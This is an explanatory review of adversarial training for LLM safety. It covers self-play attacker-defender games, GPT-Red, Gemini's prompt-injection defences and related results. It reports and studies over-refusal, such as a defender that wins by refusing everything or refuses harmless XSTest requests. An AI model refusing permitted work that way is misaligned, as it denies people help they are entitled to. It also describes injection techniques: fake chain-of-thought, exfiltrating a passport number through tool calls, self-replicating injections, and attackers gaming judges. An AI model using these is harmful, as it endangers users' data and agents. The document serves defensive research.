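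Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the game, the defender replies safely to every possible query at equilibrium. In this version, an unsafe reply scores −1, every safe reply scores at least 0, and a refusal always counts as safe. Suppose some query still drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could then hold the defender to −1 by sending only that query. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender must already be scoring −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

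The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness, so a model that refuses everything can satisfy it. Suppose that for at least one query, no response scores higher than a refusal. If the attacker always sends that query and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

The reward used in training is meant to rule this out. A defender that refuses everything scores 0 on harmless queries when it could have scored 2, so the attacker will send harmless queries and the defender will gain by answering them. But the change weakens the link to the theorem, because with equal weights, a harmful answer to a query the judge considers harmless also scores 0, so a score of at least 0 no longer implies a safe reply.

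### Why training need not reach the equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but, as Liu and colleagues point out, doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. The proof also assumes that the attacker can switch to any query that works. A real attacker is a finite model that learns from the queries it happens to sample, so it can go through training without writing the one that would succeed. The defender then gets no training signal to fix that weakness, and both players' scores can stabilize even though the players are far from an equilibrium.

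"Safe" also means only what the judge scores as safe. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an attacker that exploited this. It was rewarded only for success, and its prompts drifted away from the harmful requests they were supposed to convey. One prompt began as a request for a social security number and ended up containing only rules for formatting the reply, but the judge still gave it a high reward.

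The results from self-play suggest that training stopped short of equilibrium. During training, the share of harmless replies to the model's own attacks stabilised near 100%. The researchers then ran other attack searches against the finished models. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request after each refusal, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. That of AutoDAN, an evolutionary search, fell from 17.0% to 10.5%. These are substantial improvements, but a defender at equilibrium would have been safe against both attacks, unless the judges disagreed about what counts as harmful. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%, and from 88% to 80% on the 7B model. The theorem doesn't cover this attack, because the game has only one turn.

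### Self-play against a fixed opponent

To test whether both sides need to keep changing, Liu and colleagues also trained each role separately. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The attacker trained alone also drifted from its instructions, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the harmful or harmless character of the original request.

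For the defender, they compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of requests. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns give attack success rates on collections of known jailbreaks. The fourth gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The last measures general conversation by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a stronger model.

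| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed requests, with ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

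Self-play roughly halved attack success rates compared with fixed training, but both methods made the model worse at conversation. Adding ordinary conversations to the training restored its conversational ability but lost some of the safety gains. Self-play then no longer had an advantage on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of self-play. All the training requests were originally undisguised, and only the versions with an active attacker rewrote some of them, so the model trained on fixed requests seems to have practised on no disguised attacks. Some of the benefit could come from seeing disguises of any kind, even ones collected in advance. The earlier MixAT experiment better isolates the effect of searching during training, because it used the same kinds of attack with and without the search. Searching still helped there.

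### Separate rewards and a head start for the attacker

By June 2026, researchers at Microsoft had built a more elaborate version called AdvGRPO, described in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. It trains two separate models with GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt with others in its group.

AdvGRPO rewards the attacker for the harm in the target's reply and, separately, for writing a coherent prompt that sticks to the goal. It rewards the defender for resisting attacks and, separately, for giving helpful answers to harmless requests. It applies GRPO's usual rescaling to each reward before adding them with chosen weights, so that one reward doesn't outweigh another just because it varies more. If the raw rewards were added instead, and the attacker's harm reward ranged from 0 to 1 within a group while its prompt reward ranged only from 0.70 to 0.75, the sum would depend almost entirely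 on harm. The drawback of rescaling each reward separately is that it also magnifies small differences that are only noise in the judge's scores.

The attacker first trains alone against a frozen model, GPT-4.1, and faces the defender only once it attacks that model well. The attacker and defender then take turns, each training for ten steps at a time. The head start matters because refusing a clumsy attack is much easier than inventing a good one. When both models started from scratch, the defender soon dominated and then had little left to learn from.

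The next table compares the resulting defenders with two other co-training methods, all applied to Qwen2.5-7B. The self-play row shows results for Liu and colleagues' method, and AdvGame trains two separate models on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No co-training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
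| Self-play | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame was safest overall but refused nearly a fifth of the harmless XSTest requests. AdvGRPO refused few of them but was less safe on WildJailbreak and DAN. Training against the larger attacker made the defender safer but also less likely to answer harmless requests that looked suspicious. Self-play's XSTest and HarmBench results are worse here than in its own paper, where the same model answered 96.0% of the XSTest requests and improved more on HarmBench. The Microsoft researchers took both results from the AdvGame paper, so differences in testing may explain the gap.

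An experiment with three runs per version tested which parts of AdvGRPO matter. Removing the attacker's head start raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, and removing separate rescaling raised it to 30.4%. But the standard deviations for those two versions were about 17 and 15 percentage points, so the differences could easily be chance. The evidence for the head start is somewhat better on HarmBench, where removing it raised the rate from 4.9% to 7.1% with much less variation.

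All these tests are static. The attacks came from outside the training, which makes them better evidence than replaying the attacker's own prompts, but none of them adapted to the defender. Even so, about a quarter of the DAN jailbreaks worked. The researchers suspect this happened because the attacker had narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. Two techniques for keeping its word choice more random didn't solve this, because an attacker can vary its wording and still use the same strategy.

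### An attacker shown no templates

In CHASE, published the same month, Markasserithodi and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking the attacker only to rewrite a request while keeping its intent, without describing or showing any jailbreak. The attacker's reward is the reply's StrongREJECT-style score multiplied by a rating of how well the reply fulfils the original request.

Training the defender with GRPO was difficult because the model's responses to the same prompt earned nearly identical rewards. The original model refused nearly every plain harmful request and complied with nearly every successful attack. GRPO still raised its refusal rate on the attacks to 48%. The researchers then sampled many replies from this partly trained model at a high randomness setting, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned the model on them along with helpful answers to harmless requests.

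One cycle of this training produced the 43.2% drop in the average score of five unfamiliar kinds of attack. For comparison, a defender trained on attacks from PAIR was also tested on a different kind of attack, as in the cross-attack table in *Active Attacks*. Training on PAIR's attacks cut PAIR's own score by 87% and 72% on two sets of requests, but the score for persuasive rewrites rose by 1% on one set and fell by 8% on the other.

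The researchers ran two more cycles, each time training the attacker further against the latest defender. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version of the defender | Average score of unfamiliar attacks | Success rate of the attacker trained against it | Average score of that attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.479 | 51% | 0.47 |
| After one cycle | 0.272 | 62% | 0.24 |
| After two cycles | 0.162 | 76% | 0.22 |
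| After three cycles | 0.115 | – | – |

The attacker's success rate rose while its score fell, because it got past refusals more often but the replies became vaguer and less convincing. A developer who counted only successes would think the defence was getting worse. The score is the better guide here, but it fell by just 0.02 between the first and second repairs, so the retrained attacker found nearly as much the second time.

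PAIR remained the most effective of the unfamiliar attacks throughout, probably because the defender had trained only on single messages. It scored 0.22 and 0.28 after three cycles. Hand-written role-play jailbreaks from a public collection still worked 27.8% of the time after one cycle.

The defender already refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests after one cycle, and the study doesn't report over-refusal results for the second and third. A 76% drop in the attack score would be much less impressive if the model had achieved it by refusing even more harmless requests.

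### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose a defender can block attack A or attack B but not both, and an unblocked attack works 60% of the time. The developer trains the defender to block A, so the attacker switches to B. The developer then trains it to block B, and the attacker returns to A. After each round of training, the latest attack always fails, but the attacker can get back to 60% by switching again. If the defender instead chose at random which attack to block, with equal probability, each attack would work only 30% of the time. Always training against the latest attack will not produce this mixture.

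A language model can probably block both, but only if it doesn't lose the first repair while learning the second. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, call this loss adversarial forgetting and measure it by

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in H_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

where $H_{t_0}$ is the set of attacks that succeeded at time $t_0$ and $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the success rate of attack $x$ at time $t$. This definition misses an important case. If the defender learned to block an attack and later lost that ability completely, the success rate would return to its old level and $F$ would be zero. Comparing the current rate with the rate just after the repair would reveal the loss.

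The usual remedy is to keep old attacks and train on them again. Yu and colleagues choose which ones by counting how often each attack has succeeded ($s$) and failed ($f$) in replays, and estimating its threat as

$$\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack that has succeeded in its only test and one that has succeeded in 19 of 28 both get an estimated success rate of 0.67, but the first estimate is much less certain. The method draws a random value for each attack from the range its record supports and replays the attacks with the highest values, so it sometimes replays uncertain ones too. It also reduces the counts of past results by a tenth every round, because old results become less reliable as the defender changes.

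The archive drops attacks that look harmless to limit its size. With the default settings, two refusals in successive rounds are enough to remove a new attack, if each replay counts as one test. If the defender later becomes vulnerable to that attack again, replaying the archive won't reveal it. Yu and colleagues report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks without a loss of general ability, but keeping a sample of discarded attacks for occasional tests would be a sensible precaution.

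Because the attacker can also forget, *DARWIN* (2026) stores attack strategies in an explicit list rather than in the attacker's weights. It also trains a separate filter instead of changing the target. Active Attacks deliberately makes its attacker forget, but keeps every successful attack in its archive.

It is less clear how often forgetting happens in practice. In CHASE, the scores of nearly all the unfamiliar attacks kept falling with each cycle, with no sign that earlier gains were lost.

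### Attackers that stay weak or narrow

When an attacker and defender train together, a falling attack success rate can mean that the defender has become strong or that the attacker has stayed weak. *CoDeL* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, helps to distinguish these by freezing one side at a time. When the attacks were fixed, their success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, after which the defender had almost nothing left to learn from them. When the attacker kept learning, the rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. When the defender was frozen instead, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The attacker was clearly able to learn, so its low success rate against a defender that was also training is better evidence of a strong defender than the zero against fixed attacks.

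Even a strong attacker may teach the defender little if its attacks are repetitive. Co-training is meant to prevent this, and it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. But Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attacks became less varied in three co-training runs. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, attacks on the same request were only 61% to 63% as varied in meaning as before training, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

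The difference probably comes from how well the defender kept up with the attacker. In Tava's runs, the typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% at the start to 40% at the end, and each defender update used no more than 64 successful attacks. If the defender doesn't close a weakness, attacks on it keep earning rewards, so training doesn't push the attacker to try anything else. Active Attacks fine-tunes its target on the whole archive and resets the attacker before each new round. Training against several defenders at once may also help, since they are unlikely to share every weakness. *GPT-Red* (2026) does this at a much larger scale.

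### Winning by refusing everything

A defender can also win by refusing every request, so nearly all these methods include harmless requests in the game, though that may not be enough. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 93.6% for those trained with it, even though both faced the same penalty for refusing harmless requests. The reasoning apparently helped the model distinguish harmful requests from ones that only looked suspicious, which the penalty alone can't train it to do.

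### The same experiment in Go

In the board game Go, nobody needs a judge to decide who won, and a program can't win by refusing to play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, through nine rounds of training against adversaries that searched for ways to beat it. The final version won most of its games against all the earlier adversaries. The researchers then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, and it won 81% of its games. It still exploited KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring, a weakness that the nine rounds were meant to remove and that human amateurs easily learn to avoid. The defence did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched eight times as many positions before each move, this adversary won only 4% of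 games, although the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% against a much deeper search. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less computation.

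## GPT-Red and Gemini: attack search in the training of released models

Most experiments that train attackers and defenders together have used small open models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, however, have used automated attack search in training models they released, and both have reported what happened when they ran the search again. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, with much less on jailbreaks.

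### One message for many victims

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5. In the paper's scenario, an attacker wants a private detail, such as a passport number, from a user's conversation with Gemini. The attacker can send the user an email or share a calendar event, but doesn't know the detail or what the conversation was about. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the correct detail to the attacker, and a program can check whether this happened.

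Such an attacker would like one message that works on many people. If $a$ is the message, $u$ the user's conversation and $d$ the private detail, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,d)}\big[S(M(u,d,a),\,d)\big]$$

where $M$ is Gemini's response and $S$ is 1 if that response sends $d$ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario. They optimised each message on some of them and measured how often it worked on others.

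The researchers used three searches. In Actor-Critic, one model writes messages and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the harmful function call. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise that probability. TAP, the branching search in which a language model rewrites the attack, uses only Gemini's output. The researchers scored each output by how few edits would turn it into the function call the attacker wanted, because a yes/no check would give TAP almost no guidance.

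In every scenario tested against Gemini 2.0 with no added defence, at least one search found a message that worked in more than 70% of test conversations. A highly successful message cost less than $10 to find.

To build the training data, the researchers gave successful attack messages to a language model, which wrote thousands of variations for new situations. To get good responses to these attacks, they added a warning at the end of the prompt, let Gemini try again, and kept the responses in which it ignored the injected instruction and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini on these responses with the warning removed, and also used reinforcement learning on attacks. This method avoids a weakness of the small agent that Zhan and colleagues broke, which had trained only on attacks it already resisted.

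### Searching again on Gemini 2.5

The researchers first replayed attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts and five tools that the training had not covered. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran the three searches from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best message from each search stole a passport number.

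| Tool | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (used in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not used in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points. But an attacker can choose the best search, and the highest success rate of any search fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email and only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. TAP found its best message after 2,160 queries in both scenarios, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 it needed on Gemini 2.0.

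The calendar result for TAP looks like overfitting to the tools used in training. That explanation doesn't fit the other two searches, whose effectiveness fell more on the calendar than on email. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides its adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate the training's effect. The researchers had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so the training may have had to offset the newer model's greater ability.

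The zero for Beam Search also needs to be interpreted with caution. When the researchers tested eight add-on defences on Gemini 2.0, old attacks did better than a fresh search in 8 of 24 cases. They suspect that a defended model can give the search a noisy signal while remaining vulnerable, so a search may fail even when effective attacks exist. A careful tester would therefore both run a new search and replay old attacks.

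Shi and colleagues acknowledge that all three searches had also supplied attacks for the training. Five months later, Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search, which was closer to a new attacker, against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, and it succeeded every time. (The table above is for the smaller Flash models.) Their task was easier because each attack had to work in only one scenario, but the result gives little reason to think the training had solved the problem.

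The same warning that helped produce the training data worked better than the training when the researchers left it in the prompt. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar was 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. However, the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, so it would hinder a user who wants the model to send a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also think the warning probably overfits to their simple test, in which the attacker needs just one function call.

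They noticed no loss of general ability from the adversarial training. Their published evidence is a public leaderboard score that matched other top models. This suggests that ordinary use didn't suffer, but it wouldn't show whether the model had become too suspicious of emails.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI's attacker, described in *GPT-Red*, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model, and calls this the largest documented safety training run.

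GPT-Red looks for two kinds of prompt injection. Indirect injections, the kind discussed so far, arrive in outside material. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as a developer's rule never to reveal a PIN. GPT-5.6's results on the two are very different.

Each round of training begins with an ordinary task from OpenAI's collection, such as researching a question or fixing code, and one of several defender models. The training program picks where an attack could appear and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to upload a secret. GPT-Red can then write an attack to a file, send it to the defender, read the response and revise the attack. It can also write code that tries many versions at once. When it submits a final attack, the program discards the practice attempts, inserts the attack into the defender's task and lets the defender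 continue.

What GPT-Red may change depends on the environment:

| Environment | What GPT-Red can edit |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Email and calendar | One tool response, such as an email body |
| Function calls | One output containing outside content |
| Coding | Selected local files or a tool response |
| Computer use | Part of a web page, such as an advert, as an image |

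GPT-Red may not edit privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for the agent. Automatic checks can also enforce a length limit or the expected format. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward, even if it works. Without these rules, GPT-Red could earn rewards by editing things that no real attacker controls, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that could never happen.

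GPT-Red receives a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender receives one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task, so it gets no reward for abandoning the task when a document looks suspicious. This differs from the zero-sum game that Liu and colleagues analysed, because both sides can fail in the same round. For direct injections, a program checks whether the defender broke a rule, and the two rewards are often exact opposites.

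The attacker can exploit even these programs. In one example, a developer's rule banned emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI's researchers say that attackers often used ambiguities like this, so some of the failures they found were flaws in the rule or the check.

### Many defenders instead of one

In early runs with one defender, the attacker often came to use only a narrow class of attacks. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many models with different weaknesses. In one experiment, the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had beaten each model on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weakness.

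The researchers also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could query the defender and refine its attacks, and a model that trained alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on direct injection tests kept out of training. The second and third attackers both searched during training, so the comparison separates the benefit of searching from the added benefit of learning, which few of the academic experiments did.

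There was also little sign that the attacker and defender were cycling through the same strategies. On the one kind of task the researchers checked, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. When they trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it trained on and was more likely to collapse.

### How good an attacker it became

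OpenAI tested GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings using scenarios from the 2025 Gray Swan contest. The researchers removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

Some of this advantage came from querying the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could practise on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red, which was trained to practise this way, did best. The paper describes the results as average success rates, so the 13% probably doesn't mean that a crowd of people would together break only 13% of the scenarios. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, where a scenario counted as broken if anyone succeeded once, the crowd beat the automated search. OpenAI's researchers add that people may still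 find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The test was small, but it shows that an attacker doesn't need full knowledge of the real system if it can practise on a close copy.

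GPT-Red's methods changed from crude commands to more elaborate ones during training. An early version found what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the target's private reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own earlier thinking. The attack was new to OpenAI, though another group discovered it at about the same time. According to the announcement, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. In the paper's test, the rates were 94.8% and 4.1%.

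GPT-5.1 had substantial training to follow the ranking of instructions, but it still failed almost every time against a kind of attack that its training had not covered. This is a case of overfitting to known attacks in a released model. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but could do so only after its attacker had found it.

### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, and then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's self-play. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had also supplied attacks for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

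The researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, and the whole field of agentic coding. The next table shows what was new in each test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Environments | Source of attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger saved attacks | Familiar | GPT-Red | Over 50% resisted |
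| Saved attacks on held-out tasks | New | GPT-Red | Over 50% resisted |
| Fresh search in contest scenarios | New | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | New | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Replayed contest attacks | New | People | None succeeded |

Resistance in the first two tests ranged from a little over half to 89%. These results look poor beside the 0.05%, mainly because OpenAI selected attacks that had worked before. They are good evidence both that training on weak attacks helps against stronger ones and that GPT-Red's archive still contained attacks that worked.

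The fresh search used the same contest scenarios in which GPT-Red had attacked GPT-5.1, but its success rate of under 4% is not directly comparable with the earlier 84%. OpenAI describes the 84% as a share of scenarios and the figure of under 4% as an average over attempts. An attacker that fails on 96% of attempts can still succeed at least once in most scenarios.

GPT-Red wrote the attacks in four of the five tests, and it had also written attacks for the training. The new environments show that GPT-5.6 didn't just memorise particular websites and tasks, but they can't show how it would do against an attacker that tends to use different kinds of attack. The fresh search could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6's responses within a session, which makes it much better than a static test, but OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-Red against GPT-5.6.

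The human attacks did come from another source, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them; one apparent success was a grading mistake. But the contestants wrote these attacks against earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks often fail on other models, so resisting old human attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist new ones the same people wrote for it.

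### What 0.05% means

A success rate of 0.05% is one success in 2,000 attempts. If every attempt had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 39\%$$

This estimate could be much too high if the successes came from a few weak spots, as in earlier tests on other models. If attacks worked 5% of the time in 1% of environments and never in the others, the average success rate would still be 0.05%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts on the same environment, averaged across environments, would be only about 1%.

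The 39% could also be too low, because attackers learn from failed attempts. OpenAI compared independent attempts with a search that had access to its earlier results, and the search succeeded more often with the same number of queries. If learning doubled the average success rate to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would rise to 63%. An attacker could also start with the environments that seem weakest, or use a kind of attack that GPT-Red never used.

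Grading errors also matter. If one in every 2,000 failed attacks were wrongly marked as a success, a model that resisted every attack would still have a measured attack success rate of 0.05%.

The 0.05% also covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added results for indirect injections to the model's system card in August. Indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest of the three. So for a Sol agent that reads untrusted email, the relevant rate is about 75 times the 0.05% in OpenAI's announcement. The smaller models did slightly better, which fits Shi and colleagues' observation that more capable models aren't automatically safer, though the differences may not mean much.

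An attacker who sends the same kind of injection to many people would care more about the expected number of successes than the chance of at least one. At a success rate of 3.77%, 1,000 attempts would produce about 38 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Real attackers would probably do worse, because OpenAI's test left out the other safeguards around its products and let GPT-Red practise on the model.

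### Results since July 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had further training of the same kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of direct ones. The table converts these figures into attacker success rates and applies the formula for independent attempts.

| Model | Injection | One attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
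|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 0.05% | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | 0.21% | 19% | 88% |

An 18-fold reduction in the success rate of indirect attacks within one generation is impressive. If the averages are roughly representative, casual attacks on Astra would rarely be worthwhile. A persistent attacker would still have a reasonable chance of succeeding. OpenAI averages the indirect results over every query to the defender. If those queries include GPT-Red's early experiments, the attacks it finally chooses probably succeed more often than the average.

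These tests still use OpenAI's own attacker. A newly trained one would be more informative, especially if it started from a different model and could learn from Astra's responses. In the Go experiments, only a newly trained adversary showed that KataGo was still vulnerable. OpenAI could similarly train a second attacker whose attacks are never used as training data, and publish how its success rate changes as it gets more computing power.

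Outside testers would add different ideas about what to attack, and they have no stake in a good result. TechRepublic wrote in August that independent tests were needed to show how well GPT-5.6's results carry over to other applications. OpenAI has since worked with Gray Swan on external injection tests for Astra. The older, fixed tests are less useful. According to GPT-5.6's system card, as quoted by the security company NeuralTrust, Sol scored 1.000 on injections in connected services such as email, but 0.910 on function calls. By September, OpenAI had retired both tests because recent models scored too well on them.

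GPT-Red has continued to find new problems. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed injections that spread like a computer worm, with agents copying them into their own emails and files. This happened only in simulations, and OpenAI plans to train future models against it. The discovery is a good reason to run the attacker continuously. It also means that the low success rates published in July did not cover everything an injection could do, since they measured whether single attacks reached their goals.

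### Usefulness and secrecy

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and its tendency to refuse legitimate requests, and found that normal capabilities were unaffected. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives figures for these checks. The claim is plausible because a defender that stops doing its task earns no reward in training, but earlier defences with similar precautions still led to too many refusals. According to Astra's system card, that model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. That comparison covers all of Astra's safety training, so it doesn't isolate the side effects of the injection training.

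An agent that has learned to distrust documents might over-refuse by ignoring a legitimate instruction in one, such as a step in a setup guide that the user asked it to follow. A test of whether the model answers harmless questions would miss this kind of over-refusal. OpenAI's requirement that defenders complete their tasks should help prevent it, at least on tasks that involve following such instructions.

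OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because it deliberately trained the model to have malicious abilities, and releasing it would give those abilities to attackers. This seems sensible, given that GPT-Red could break nearly every system it attacked. But outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's tests or use GPT-Red to check another company's model. They have to build their own attack models, and few have the computing power to train one on this scale.

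### From injections to harmful requests

These results are much weaker evidence about whether a model will refuse harmful requests. Instructions in a web page have no authority over an agent unless the user gives them some, so a model can learn to ignore them regardless of their content. But a user has the right to ask about chemistry, so the model has to judge whether the answer would be dangerous. Many legitimate questions are close to harmful ones, whereas an agent summarizing an email rarely has a legitimate reason to send passwords to a stranger.

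Success is also harder to judge for jailbreaks. GPT-Red's reward for them depended on how close the reply came to the most harmful possible answer. The researchers rejected implausible conversations, as well as attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked the model to translate or reformat it, since the reply would tell the user nothing new. These filters exclude some of the useless successes that misled earlier studies, but the reward still relies on a rubric instead of a simple check of what the agent did. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations than on text injections, and the paper gives no results for GPT-5.6's resistance to jailbreaks.

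OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions of Sol and Luna released for ChatGPT in August, provides some evidence that the benefit of training against injections did not carry over to jailbreaks. When OpenAI tested these models with attackers that adapt over several turns, the models resisted jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors. OpenAI calls these results directional because it was still changing the test. It also ran the test at the lowest reasoning settings, while GPT-5.6's injection results used high ones. Still, if training against injections had greatly strengthened refusals, some improvement should have appeared.

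OpenAI's other precautions suggest that it doesn't expect training alone to stop jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model and can interrupt an unsafe answer. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. They also hinder some legitimate users, who can retry their requests on a less capable model.

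Astra's results are more encouraging. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them written by an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that had been kept out of training and were quite different from the training attackers. A model passes this test only if it gives no harmful help in any of $n$ attacks, and Astra did better than earlier models. Unlike GPT-5.6's injection tests, this test used new attackers as well as a new environment.

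The comparison on the fixed jailbreaks probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's attackers wrote those prompts to break earlier models, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were bound to do badly on them, as the company points out. The adaptive test is fairer. Astra also had new robustness training beyond the methods described for GPT-Red, so its better refusals may come more from training aimed at jailbreaks than from what it learned from prompt injections.

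## Anvil: measuring how much search a safeguard withstands

OpenAI judged its models mainly by how often GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. A developer can also count how many requests an attacker sends before a safeguard fails. Anthropic did this with Anvil, a system of Claude agents that search for weaknesses in the company's own safeguards, and published the results in November 2026. After a series of updates to one safeguard, attacks from a fixed collection almost stopped working. Anvil could still get past the safeguard, but it needed about three times as many requests as before.

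### A reasoning agent as the attacker

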